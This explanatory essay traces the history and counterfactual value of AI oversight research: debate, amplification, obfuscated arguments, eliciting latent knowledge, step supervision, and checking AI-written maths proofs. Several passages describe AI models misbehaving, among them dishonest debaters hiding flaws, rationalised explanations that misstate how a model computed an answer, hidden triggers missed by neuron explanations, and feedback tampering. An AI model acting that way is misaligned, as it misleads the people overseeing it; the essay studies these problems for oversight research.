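The twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, like 11 and 13. You might write it in Lean as "for every N there are two different primes p and q, both larger than N, with p − q ≤ 2". But when Lean subtracts one natural number from another, it returns 0 if the answer would be negative, so 7 − 101 is 0. Any two primes with the smaller one first therefore meet the condition. This statement is much easier to prove than the conjecture, and Lean's kernel would accept a short, valid proof of it. To catch errors like this, somebody has to read the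 statement and every definition it uses, which can be a lot of text for advanced mathematics.

A formal proof may also fail to match the paper published with it. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow, and a formal version in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by a team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge, which found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI said its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem probably holds, but the Lean check gives no assurance that the written proof is correct.

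Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. In August, OpenAI announced ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. OpenAI had said that no one had made progress on the main result for the problems in at least a decade. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that the accompanying file listed its review status as "agent-reviewed". In May, by contrast, OpenAI had privately sent a proof about distances between points in the plane to independent mathematicians, and nine of them wrote a companion paper.

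### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Using nine mathematicians for each proof is not sustainable. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version.

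OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing 722, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A wrong sign had invalidated the main argument of one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on, Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (late November 2026) credits outside experts.

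Three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn, about 0.4%, but that counts only errors found within a day. Infobae adds that OpenAI later corrected other manuscripts whose errors had invalidated their conclusions. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the more than half that have no Lean proof. Infobae's November report puts the share with Lean proofs at 42%, the same as the October coverage, though it may be repeating the older figure.

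Independent checking has been slow. According to Infobae, Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and thought seven were relevant, one of which had a Lean proof. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* said the advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted had confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times Australia says the group has not endorsed the findings. By late November, there was no public count of how many results outside experts had accepted.

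Any specialist could confirm the sign error once somebody had found the line, so it isn't an example of obfuscation. It is closer to the shared-assumption problem, because three manuscripts that might have looked like separate achievements all failed on the same mistake. The errors found so far can't show how common unlocatable flaws are, because a flaw that nobody can locate doesn't lead to a withdrawal. Mathematicians might find out by picking fifty of the unformalised proofs at random and having each one written out in Lean. The failures would give an estimate of the error rate, including errors that ordinary readers had missed.

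Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. How much readers should trust an unchecked proof depends on how often the model writes convincing proofs of false statements, and they can't learn that rate from a selection of successes. Kirgis and colleagues make the same complaint about developers who submit many AI-written papers to conferences and report only the acceptances.

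OpenAI handled its next results differently. In late October it claimed to have disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain puzzles must take to solve. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI released the text and a Lean version at the request of the experts coordinating the check. Two of them, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, helped to formulate the hypothesis. OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof of a claimed result in quantum physics while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so outsiders cannot yet examine it.

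### Stated reasons and the real ones

In his 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said that the reasons a model gives may be rationalisations, produced to support a conclusion it reached in some other way. This doesn't matter for a proof, because a valid proof is valid however the model found it, but it does matter for a fuzzy judgement. Suppose a model reviews a safety study and gives three good reasons for calling it sound, but was actually swayed by the study's confident tone. All three reasons may be true, but you were relying on the model to judge whether they were enough, and it based that judgement on tone.

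In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway inside the model estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one. That is a correct way to add, and the model presumably learned the explanation from human writing in its training data, but it doesn't describe what the model did.

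Lindsey and colleagues caught the mismatch by looking inside the network, so interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, can expose a rationalisation. Their method replaces parts of the model with an approximation that people can read more easily, then traces which pieces influence which. But the explanation leaves out whatever the approximation misses. They reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases it captured only part of the computation.

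An explanation can pass a sensible test and still leave out the part that matters. In 2023 an OpenAI team that included Leike and William Saunders had GPT-4 write explanations of individual neurons in the older model GPT-2. To score each explanation, they had GPT-4 use it to predict when the neuron would be active, then compared the predictions with the neuron's real activity. A neuron might respond to legal language and also to an odd phrase that appears once in a million words. The explanation "responds to legal language" would score almost perfectly on ordinary text. But if the phrase triggers bad behaviour, that explanation omits what a safety reviewer most needs to know.

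You could reward a second model for finding inputs on which an explanation fails, much as debate rewards Bob for finding a flaw. That would catch many bad explanations. But the second model would have to come across the phrase that makes the explanation fail. If it can't, the reviewer sees an explanation in which an able critic failed to find a flaw.

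## Which of these ideas would have appeared anyway

Obfuscated arguments, step supervision and eliciting latent knowledge all have some link to debate or amplification. Debate and amplification research deserves credit for the part of each idea's effect that would not have happened, or would have come later, without it. This is called the research's counterfactual credit. If another group would have had the same idea six months later, for example, the research brought it forward by only six months.

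### Why a citation does not show influence

Researchers often cite work that had little or no influence on their own. In *Status drives how we cite*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) asked 9,380 researchers who had published papers in 2015 about works they had cited. Respondents rated each work's influence on their research choices from 1 (the paper would have been very similar without it) to 5 (it motivated the entire project). They gave 54% of the 17,154 references a 1 or a 2, and a 2 might mean a sentence or two added to the discussion. They first came across about 42% of their references after the early part of the project, too late to affect the choice of topic.

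The chance that a reference had a major influence on the paper citing it rose with its citation count, from 6.2% for a reference cited once to 15.6% for one cited 1,000 times. The 2018 debate paper is well known in its field, so it is more likely than most references to have had a major influence on a paper that cites it, though it probably did not.

Asking authors directly is better, though they can be wrong too. *Measuring academic influence* (2015) counts a reference as influential if the citing authors say it was, but notes that they may have absorbed an idea without noticing or may deny an influence out of jealousy. People who worked together at OpenAI seem more likely to overstate each other's influence than to miss or deny it, since colleagues tend to thank each other generously.

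### Four kinds of evidence

It helps to ask four things about each idea:

1. Who stated it first?
2. Do later authors say that it changed their work, and how?
3. Did anyone else find it independently?
4. How long would an independent discovery have taken?

The fourth answer is always an estimate, and people who study science disagree about how long such delays usually are. The sociologist Robert Merton thought they were short. John Hedley Brooke summarises Merton's view as saying that simultaneous discovery is the rule, and that when only one person makes a discovery, somebody else was usually about to make it. Merton's evidence included how much scientists worry about being first.

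Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects figures that suggest longer delays. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to their current project, which implies a risk of about 2.5% over a whole project. In structural biology, separate teams had independently worked on 2.9% of proteins. If the chance of someone else publishing an idea is 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody else has published it after 20 years.

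That calculation treats all ideas alike, but Clancy thinks rediscovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big. The number of people looking for an idea matters a great deal. If the chance of rediscovery is 2.5% a year, an idea has an 88% chance of not being rediscovered within five years. At 30% a year, which seems plausible for a technique that several AI labs want, that chance is 17%.

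Another difficulty is that people stop looking for an idea once they can read about it. Soviet and American mathematicians are a rare exception, because the Cold War kept them apart for decades. Clancy quotes Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years, even after asking everyone in America who might know how to solve it. After the barriers came down, he turned to a Soviet mathematician, whose colleagues had done a lot of work on such problems. Alignment researchers all read the same websites, so their field has no comparable test.

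According to *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, people who want their research to make a difference should study discoveries that nobody else was close to making. A commenter on the post replied that such discoveries are hard to identify unless the world ignored them for a long time, as it ignored Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity. By the time anyone paid attention to Mendel's work, several other scientists had found the laws independently, so his being first may have had little effect.

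### Older roots

Several parts of debate and amplification existed before 2018. In 1981 Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer published the result behind debate's main theorem, that a game of alternating moves can decide everything in PSPACE. Interactive proofs followed later in the decade. In 2011 Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum described how a weak computer can have two servers run the same long program. If the servers' answers differ, the weak computer uses binary search to find the first step where they disagree, and redoes only that step. This closely resembles the debate over a million receipts, but no step involves human judgement.

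Self-play goes back at least to the 1950s, when Arthur Samuel had a draughts program learn from games against itself. In 2017 two groups separately published the training loop that amplification resembles, in which a network learns to imitate its own slower, more careful play. Christiano had described HCH the year before, so he didn't take the loop from them, but it would clearly have been published anyway.

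Managers have also divided mental work among people who each see only part of it. In the 1790s Gaspard de Prony produced enormous tables of logarithms for the French government. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group turned them into simple instructions, and 60 to 80 people, most of whom knew little more than how to add and subtract, did the calculations. Ought wanted to know whether the same approach works for thinking that nobody has reduced to arithmetic.

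### The ideas compared

The delays in the last column are guesses based on the other columns, and a well-informed reader could reasonably double or halve them.

| Idea | Earliest statement | What later researchers report | Independent discovery | Guessed delay without debate and amplification research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated arguments | Barnes and Christiano, 2020; Irving and others raised the general problem earlier | Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a debate protocol to avoid them | None known | Five years or more |
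| Doubly-efficient debate | Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2023 | Holland and colleagues analysed its weaknesses | Yes for ordinary programs, none known for human judgement | Five years or more for the human version |
| Supervision of reasoning steps | OpenAI's verifiers from 2021 came close; Ought made the safety case in 2022 | Uesato and colleagues took their framing from Ought | Yes, in 2022 | Months for the technique, years for the safety case |
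| Critique training | Irving and colleagues, 2018, as a step towards debate | OpenAI's teams credit recursive reward modelling at least as much | Probable | About a year |
| Legibility training | Anil and colleagues, 2021 | They start from interactive proofs and list debate as related work | The method came from outside debate | Little or none |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Christiano, 2020, then the 2021 report | Mallen and colleagues extend it; Burns and colleagues treat theirs as a separate problem | Yes for reading internal states, none known for the worst-case problem | From none to decades, depending on the version |
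| Using each AI generation to align the next | I. J. Good, 1965 | Recent plans credit Leike, Carlsmith and Clymer | Yes, decades earlier | None for the idea, years for amplification's list of conditions |

### Obfuscated arguments

Of these ideas, Barnes and Christiano's seems the least likely to have appeared soon without them. Their new finding was that human debaters could often build obfuscated arguments in practice. It clearly changed later research, since the stated purpose of prover-estimator debate is to avoid obfuscation.

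A theorist might have found the general problem of obfuscated arguments within a few years anyway, starting from a simple model or from a related result about finance. Irving said in the 80,000 Hours interview that a theoretical model of the problem is easy to write down. Around 2010, the economists and computer scientists Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak, Markus Brunnermeier and Rong Ge showed that a bank selling bundles of loans could hide bad ones so that, under a standard assumption about computationally hard problems, no buyer could detect them with a realistic amount of computing. Their case differs from an obfuscated argument because the bank knows where the bad loans are, while the liar doesn't know where the flaw is.

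It is much less likely that a theorist would have learned how often capable people run into the problem in practice. Barnes found out by having people argue about physics for months, which few AI researchers do. When Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked her in 2021 whether others should run such experiments, she said that debate was unusually well suited to them. Acting out an amplification tree with 30 nodes takes 30 people, while a debate needs only two debaters and a judge. So the experiment depended on somebody having already proposed debate. Irving also hired Barnes into OpenAI, and another company probably wouldn't have paid for this work in 2019.

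The main reservation about this discovery is that it concerned a defect in the research programme's own method, so it would have been less useful to people who had never heard of debate. If Irving is right that the defect affects every oversight method, the discovery matters much more. So far the evidence for his claim is an argument about what limited models can do, and nobody has publicly shown a trained model winning by exploiting the defect.

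### Supervision of reasoning steps

Ought influenced the work on step supervision, since Uesato and colleagues say they took their framing from its post. But the technique would have appeared within months anyway. Ought published the post in April 2022, and in June a team at Peking University and Microsoft, led by Yifei Li, released a verifier for individual reasoning steps, too soon for the post to have prompted it. OpenAI's work on verifiers was also moving toward checking individual steps.

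Even those months may have made little difference, because developers could instead reward correct final answers, as DeepSeek did with R1. An idea's counterfactual value depends on how good the alternative was, and for maths this alternative turned out to be better.

The safety argument about tampering with feedback, however, has no obvious use for a team trying to raise maths scores. It came from a small number of people around Christiano, Ought and DeepMind, and without them it could easily have taken several more years to appear. Developers have adopted the technique far more widely than the argument.

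### Eliciting latent knowledge

This case is the hardest to judge because the name covers at least three ideas. The broadest is that a network contains information that doesn't appear in its output. Researchers had been training small classifiers on networks' internal activations since at least 2016, so work on hidden knowledge would have happened under another name.

The second idea is the distinction between a direct translator and a human simulator, which *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* introduced in 2021 using the example of a vault and its camera. A team that didn't know that report could have drawn the distinction in 2023, after seeing Farquhar and colleagues' probes follow the opinion of Alice, a character in the prompts. This suggests a delay of about two years. But Farquhar and colleagues knew the report, so their work isn't an independent discovery, and nobody can say whether a team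 that didn't know it would have thought to include Alice's opinion.

The third idea is the requirement that a method work on any model, however alien its concepts. Christiano and his colleagues can claim the most credit for this one, because hardly anyone outside their circle was asking for it and it might have gone unstated for decades. Most later researchers dropped the requirement, and it is the least used part of the original idea.

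Researchers on debate and amplification also deserve credit for the complexity results that treat human judgement as a black box and for amplification's list of conditions for trusting a chain of AI systems, but not for interactive proofs, step verifiers or the hope that AI will help to align its successors. The self-critique that Irving believes labs use in training would probably have appeared without them, because any company with a good language model and too few human raters would have tried using the model to grade answers.

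### Christiano's own accounting

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) asks how much difference his own work made. Between 2017 and 2020 he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He saw it as a first step towards methods like amplification. Irving joined OpenAI in 2017 planning to start with RLHF and then move on to debate. The basic method came before both proposals, but Christiano and Irving worked on it when they did partly because they wanted to build amplification and debate.

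Christiano thought people were certain to use RLHF eventually, even without him, and that doing it early let researchers start sooner on the harder problems that come after it. His "wild" guess at the downside was that he had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and brought powerful AI a few days closer.

One commenter on the post thought this estimate was far too low. The commenter argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. ChatGPT's success, in the commenter's view, had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and was worth something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI. The commenter added that no lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF pipeline except Anthropic, which had many of the same people as OpenAI. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved too, that OpenAI had released ChatGPT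 in a form that was much easier to use, and that training on good example conversations would have worked about as well as RLHF.

Christiano and the commenter partly converged. Given the commenter's estimate that total AI investment was $200–500 billion, Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT had raised it by 2–5%. He thought the release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, while the commenter thought it was 8 to 16 weeks. They still disagreed about the substitute for RLHF. The commenter later pointed to Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, which people guessed had been trained without RLHF, as a sign that the alternatives were much worse.

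Another objection was that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, good or bad. He answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters" and that this is the main effect of most science and engineering. This seems right, but it means the benefit has to be measured in time. That leads to the objection Christiano found most compelling, which is that people could have worked on something else while waiting for better models. The work meant to follow RLHF mostly failed on models of GPT-3's size and began to work later. He had expected debate and decomposition to show interesting results on a smaller version of GPT-3, and he was off by about two orders of magnitude.

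His figures are guesses about his own work, so they deserve limited weight. The method is still good because it involves estimating how much sooner something happened, what people would have used instead, and what harm came with it.

### What an earlier idea is worth: an illustration

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a project brings an idea forward by two years and ten researchers use it. The gain is at most 20 researcher-years, and it reaches 20 only if they would otherwise have achieved nothing in that time. If the idea makes their work a quarter more productive, the gain is 5 researcher-years. If the models of the time are also too weak for the idea to be useful in the first year, as Christiano found with debate, the gain falls to 2.5.

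The project also took researchers' time. Barnes and Christiano thanked six other people for building software, designing rules or playing in many debates. If a project like theirs took the equivalent of four people working full time for 18 months, it used 6 researcher-years. It would then be well worth doing if it gained the upper limit of 20 researcher-years, but a loss if it gained only 5 or 2.5. With 100 users instead of ten, even the most pessimistic gain would be 25.

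So the number of people who take up an idea can matter more than the exact length of the delay, and for most of the ideas in the table that number is small. The sum includes only labour, so it leaves out any large mistake that a developer avoids because someone explained a problem in time.

### People who moved on

A research programme also trains people and introduces them to each other, and they take what they learned to other jobs. This influence is separate from that of the original idea, because someone can have a large effect after dropping it.

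Christiano took the idea with him when he left OpenAI. He left at the start of 2021 to return to theory, founded the Alignment Research Center, and published the report on eliciting latent knowledge that December. One of his co-authors, Mark Xu, had taken part in many of Barnes's physics debates. The report has the same aim as those debates, to learn everything a model knows, so we can trace it to debate research with some confidence.

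William Saunders worked on Ought's experiment with isolated judges, built the web interface for the physics debates, and then led OpenAI's 2022 study of critiques. All three projects tested whether people can find the flaw in something they can't easily check. His earlier work probably shaped the critiques study, but OpenAI had the models and a team under Leike that wanted this kind of research, so someone else there might have done a similar study a little later.

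Debate would have far less institutional support without Irving, who went from OpenAI to DeepMind, then to the UK AI Security Institute, where he was chief scientist, and in 2026 to Resolution. The institute's alignment team ran the £30 million Alignment Project, which funded some of the theoretical work that debate needs. Resolution hopes to raise $100–150 million initially and to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, and scalable oversight, including debate and amplification, is one of its five research areas. But Irving says he joined the institute mainly to work on policy and left for family reasons. Britain would have had an AI institute even if debate had never been proposed, and another chief scientist would probably have funded different research.

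Barnes is the hardest of the four to assess. Before working on debate, she was a research assistant to Shane Legg, DeepMind's chief scientist. She had stopped working on debate by 2021, and later started a team at the Alignment Research Center to test what AI models can do without human help. In 2023 the team became an independent organisation, METR. It is best known for measuring the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. Irving calls the result "a METR curve", and says governments took METR's findings more seriously when his institute presented them alongside its own.

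None of METR's measurements use debate or amplification. Barnes's time on debate gave her a close working relationship with Christiano, whose organisation housed her team at first, and practice in running slow, careful experiments with skilled people. Both probably helped. But OpenAI had picked her because she was capable, and a capable person worried about AI might have started something like METR from a job at DeepMind.

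## Whether clearer concepts justify research that is never deployed

Christiano, Irving and Barnes spent years on debate and amplification, which no developer is known to have used in full on a frontier model. One defence of their work is that it helped people think more clearly about supervising AI. MIRI made the same defence of its own research, which gave developers little they could use, and called the aim "deconfusion".

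### Deconfusion at MIRI

In *2018 Update* (2018), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, defined deconfusion as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His first example was infinity. Eight plus infinity is still infinity, so a ten-year-old who subtracts infinity from both sides seems to get 8 = 0. Soares wrote that the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused, but that students today don't have to be, because Georg Cantor and others found better concepts.

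Cantor counted two collections as the same size if you can pair off their members. If you add eight items to the front of an endless list, each old item moves down eight places and the list stays the same size. But "infinity minus infinity" has no single answer. Removing every number above 8 from 1, 2, 3 and so on leaves eight numbers, while removing the even numbers leaves infinitely many. So the subtraction that gave 8 = 0 was invalid.

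Soares also pointed to electromagnetism. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with laboratory notes, guided by an intuition he couldn't put in a form others could use. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and expressed it in three lines of mathematics, and the field then grew quickly.

MIRI's example was logical induction, a 2016 method for giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Machine learning researchers don't use it, and Soares said they weren't supposed to. He was excited because nobody could write down any such theory a few years earlier. He thought that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle", and that nobody could yet name the alignment problem precisely.

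Soares's definition describes what confusion is like but gives no test for when it is gone. Adam Shimi tried to be more exact in *Looking Deeper at Deconfusion* (2021). In his account, you deconfuse an idea by explaining it in terms of better-understood ones, always for some purpose, even if only curiosity. The purpose determines which version of the idea is good enough. He also listed signs of confusion, such as contradicting yourself from one day to the next, disagreeing with someone without ever finding the point on which you differ, and sliding between two meanings of a word without noticing. The dishonest player in the ice debates deliberately switched between meanings of "the iceberg".

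When a reader asked which good alignment research was not deconfusion, Shimi's examples included amplification and debate. He counts any proposed solution to alignment as mostly problem solving, though studying it may reveal new confusions. The history of debate fits this view, since Barnes and Christiano were trying to make debate work and described obfuscated arguments because they couldn't. If clearer concepts are to justify the research, they have to be worth the effort of the whole project, even though they were a by-product.

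### The argument in steps

Soares supplies most of the parts of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People can't solve some problems until someone poses them properly.
2. Posing them properly is separate work, which people building AI systems won't do along the way.
3. The resulting concepts help people who never use the method the concepts came from.
4. This help is worth more than whatever the same researchers would otherwise have done.

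MIRI's researchers held a strong version of the first step. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, collected the arguments for MIRI's work and distinguished the claim that the research has some value from the claim that nobody can hope to align advanced AI without it, just as nobody could have flown to the Moon without calculus. Engineers have built very capable deep learning models without much theory, which is a reason to doubt the second claim. Defenders of debate need only the more modest claim that researchers can't make progress on some questions about oversight until someone states them well.

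Soares supports the second step by arguing that AI developers can succeed without understanding what they are doing. Evolution produced human intelligence with no model of it, and humans then used their intelligence for things like ice cream and birth control, which don't serve the purpose evolution selected for. Training might similarly produce a capable system with unintended goals, so building one doesn't prove that anyone knows how to give it the intended ones. Soares also thought that some confusions can't be resolved until others have been. If so, hiring more people later won't make up for a late start.

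According to Rice and Manheim, Richard Ngo objected that machine learning research also clears up confusion. Farquhar and colleagues' probe experiments support him, because they made the difference between what a model knows and what a character in its prompt believes much easier to see. So the second step holds only for confusions that practical work doesn't happen to encounter.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raises another objection, that a vague theory gives too little support for further work. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if it can support at least two further levels of theory or design. The concept of obfuscated arguments does fairly well by this standard. Later theorists drew a definition of stability from Barnes and Christiano's informal account, and Li and colleagues' lower bound on human judgements rests on a version of that definition. But neither the definition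 nor the bound is a working system yet.

### What would count as success

The third step needs evidence that the concepts had an effect. One sign is that a question has become precise enough that people who disagree about the answer would agree on what could settle it. The ELK report let researchers move from asking whether a model was telling the truth to asking whether training favours a direct translator over a human simulator. They could then reject a proposal by describing a human simulator that it would reward. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that the main benefit of MIRI's kind of research comes from "posing understandable problems crisply enough so that people can see they are open".

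When researchers give up a hope, their reason for doing so can also be useful to others. Barnes and Christiano gave up hoping that debate would establish nearly everything the debaters know, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues learned from their reason what new rules had to deal with. Shimi's *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (2021) describes a less useful kind of failure, in which an argument that seemed clear doesn't hold up and researchers can't extract a reason that would help anybody else.

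The best evidence would be a group outside debate research changing its plans because of these concepts, but that is also the hardest evidence to find. The clear cases come from debate research itself, such as Barnes and Christiano's move to other work and the later debate protocols. A developer that stopped relying on AI graders because of obfuscated arguments would be a much stronger case, but none has publicly said that it did.

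Using the vocabulary counts for much less. Deep Cogito kept the name "iterated amplification" but removed the person from the loop. A rough test is whether deleting the term would change anything else. Deleting "latent knowledge" from the research on facts that models hold but don't express would leave the experiments the same. But Mallen and colleagues trained probes on easy questions and tested them on hard ones because of a question in the ELK report about whether honesty would carry over in that way.

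Some cases fall in between. In 2022 Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, wrote "Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion", which takes its name from the game in the ELK report. The post appears on LessWrong's *Deconfusion* page. This counts as influence on research only if people then use the game's method to work through other problems.

### Telling insight from failure

Clarity is hard to measure, so researchers whose method fails can always say they learned something. Soares admitted that outsiders had to judge MIRI's progress mostly by abstract arguments, with little support from demonstrations. He added that a clarified point usually sounds obvious once stated, which makes it hard to present as an achievement. That may well be true, but researchers who had achieved nothing could say the same.

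*The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024) offers a reply by comparing two imaginary researchers. One works on a hard problem and has no results, so her funders may stop paying. The other picks an easy problem, produces results and keeps his funding. Funders can measure his progress, but not whether it makes humanity safer. This is a fair warning against funding only what is easy to measure, but it gives no reason to think the first researcher's work is good, so funders still need a way to judge work like hers.

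Researchers can set a target in advance, as Barnes and Christiano did for their judges' accuracy. They reported the problem they couldn't solve. If they had asked only whether debate helped judges a little, they might have reported a success and missed this more important finding.

Another way is to try the concept on very different cases. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher whose approach Shimi was describing, replied that he doesn't expect to clarify a concept well with fewer than three uses, and compared this to triangulating a point on a map. The concept of an obfuscated argument came from physics debates and also applies to amplification. It is useful in AI-written research partly because it doesn't cover every mistake. For example, it excludes the sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts, which a better critic could have caught.

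Mathematics doesn't guarantee clarity either. Shimi admitted that he had rushed to a formal definition of goal-directedness and then studied the definition instead of the idea. But other people can check a formal definition, which is how outside researchers found the error in the first definition of stability.

### What else the researchers could have done

Even if debate and amplification produced useful concepts, the researchers who developed them could have improved methods that developers already use instead. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* calls iterated amplification and ELK useful contributions, but doubts that ARC's later work on heuristic arguments will help, because almost all progress in deep learning has been empirical. A commenter on *PSA* goes further and expects people to align AI by trial and error, with a narrow understanding of current models. In that case, good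 research would address questions that can be tested on today's models, such as whether you can tell that a model is going wrong by reading its chain of thought.

The comparison depends on how many people already work on each kind of problem. In an October 2025 talk, written up by Edmund Lau and others as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Irving estimated that all alignment research so far totals a few thousand person-years, most of it spent on a handful of approaches. If the total is 3,000, a project that takes six person-years would equal 0.2% of it. Irving argued that a new way of framing a problem can suddenly make it tractable, as a few ideas about operations that are easy to do but hard to undo made public-key cryptography possible. A field that has tried few approaches is more likely to find such an idea. This is a good argument for doing some conceptual research, but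 it doesn't justify any particular project.

Practical work, the alternative to debate, may be worth less than it seems because it also has downsides. Christiano thought his work on RLHF had brought powerful AI slightly closer, and *What just happened?* argues that, by any widely used definition, alignment research is no longer robustly good for the world.

Conceptual research can also speed up AI, and Wei Dai gave this as a reason for giving up decision theory. Soares considered whether deconfusion might resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates upper and lower limits for each result and so makes computers more trustworthy without making them faster. Or it might resemble probability theory, which helped people invent machine learning. Amplification already resembles probability theory to some extent, since Deep Cogito uses a version of it to make models more capable.

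The objection is therefore weak against Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, which needed few people and produced a result that probably would not have appeared soon otherwise. It is stronger against a large, permanent programme, which takes many more skilled people away from other work.

### Whether anyone acts in time

Clear concepts help only if someone acts on them. MIRI made this less likely in 2018 when it decided to keep most new results private, partly because publishing them might help developers build more capable AI. Soares argued that outsiders would gain little from half-finished ideas, just as most scientists could skip Faraday's notes and wait for Maxwell's work. But outsiders can't benefit at all from concepts they never see. Barnes and Christiano, by contrast, published their failures, so other researchers could build on them.

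Publication alone has not changed how developers train frontier models. Irving replies that evidence about how hard alignment is could still guide policy, deployment decisions and judgements about how much time people need. He thinks this makes the research useful even if every attempted solution fails.

A failed research programme can be weak or strong evidence that alignment is fundamentally hard, depending on how it fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that you think there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard. A programme would fail 90% of the time if it is and 70% of the time if it isn't, because most research fails anyway. A failure then raises your estimate only to about 56%. Now suppose the programme identifies a specific obstacle, which would happen 30% of the time if alignment is hard and 3% of the time if it isn't. That raises your estimate from 50% to about 91%. Li and colleagues'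 lower bound is such an obstacle, but it applies only to one family of debate rules and doesn't show that alignment as a whole is hard.

Negative results can also arrive too late. Rice and Manheim find this worry in a critique by Daniel Dewey, who was at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. If developers build advanced AI before the theory is ready, the theory makes no difference. MIRI came to share much of this pessimism. Soares and Yudkowsky decided that their past alignment research had failed, and the institute turned to policy and public outreach with its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*.

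The work on obfuscated arguments was better timed. Barnes and Christiano described the problem before anyone depended on debate to supervise a powerful system, so nobody had to abandon a method already in use.

### Two current positions

Resolution's founders argue for theory on a much larger scale. In their June 2026 announcement, they wrote that experiments at AI labs are unlikely to give people high confidence, before anyone trains a superintelligence, that it will turn out well. They want principled reasons to expect that a model which behaves well in tests will also behave well where nobody can test it. They also think theory will help automate research, because agents can produce far more ideas than people can judge, and theory and experiments together screen out more false progress than either alone. They write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", but accept that their theories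 will describe simplified systems, so even a formal proof will leave something to test by experiment.

Resolution would study debate alongside learning theory, because its researchers want to know which strategies training can reach. If honesty is the best strategy in theory but training can't reach it, debate is useless. The researchers expect to look for obstacles as well as solutions, and chose to stay outside the labs partly because "we might need to yell". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed that independence in *Import AI 461*, but this doesn't commit Anthropic to listen to Resolution.

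Resolution's founders concede that existing non-profits working on theory haven't changed how frontier models are trained, so their case depends on size and automation succeeding where small groups have not. They also acknowledge that alignment has too few experienced researchers and that Resolution may compete with other organisations for them.

In a 2025 reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes said she was excited about experiments to make debate work in practice and "a bit less excited about pure theory work", though she thought mixing the two could help. Irving agreed that experiments were needed and hoped to build datasets that test for obfuscated arguments.

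Pfau's proposed experiment shows how theory and experiments can fit together. The debaters see a textbook proof and argue about whether it uses a particular theorem, while the judge can't see the proof. The dishonest debater can describe a different correct proof, so showing that a proof works doesn't establish whether the textbook's proof uses the theorem. The honest debater has to argue from what makes a proof natural, and nobody knows whether people can make such arguments stable. Theory defines stability, and the experiment would estimate how often real questions allow it. Because the experimenters would know the right answers, they could also hold the judges to Barnes's strict standard.

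Barnes and Resolution disagree more about where the next researcher should work than about whether theory is useful. Judging by the history of debate, Barnes has the better case on finding problems, because people learned by playing the game how easily a liar could build an obfuscated argument. Theorists have the better case on how far a problem extends, since no number of games could prove a limit on every set of rules of a given kind. For a project the size of the physics debates, a useful concept can be enough to justify the effort. An organisation of Resolution's planned size should have to show more, such as a training run that a developer changed or decided not to start because of the research.
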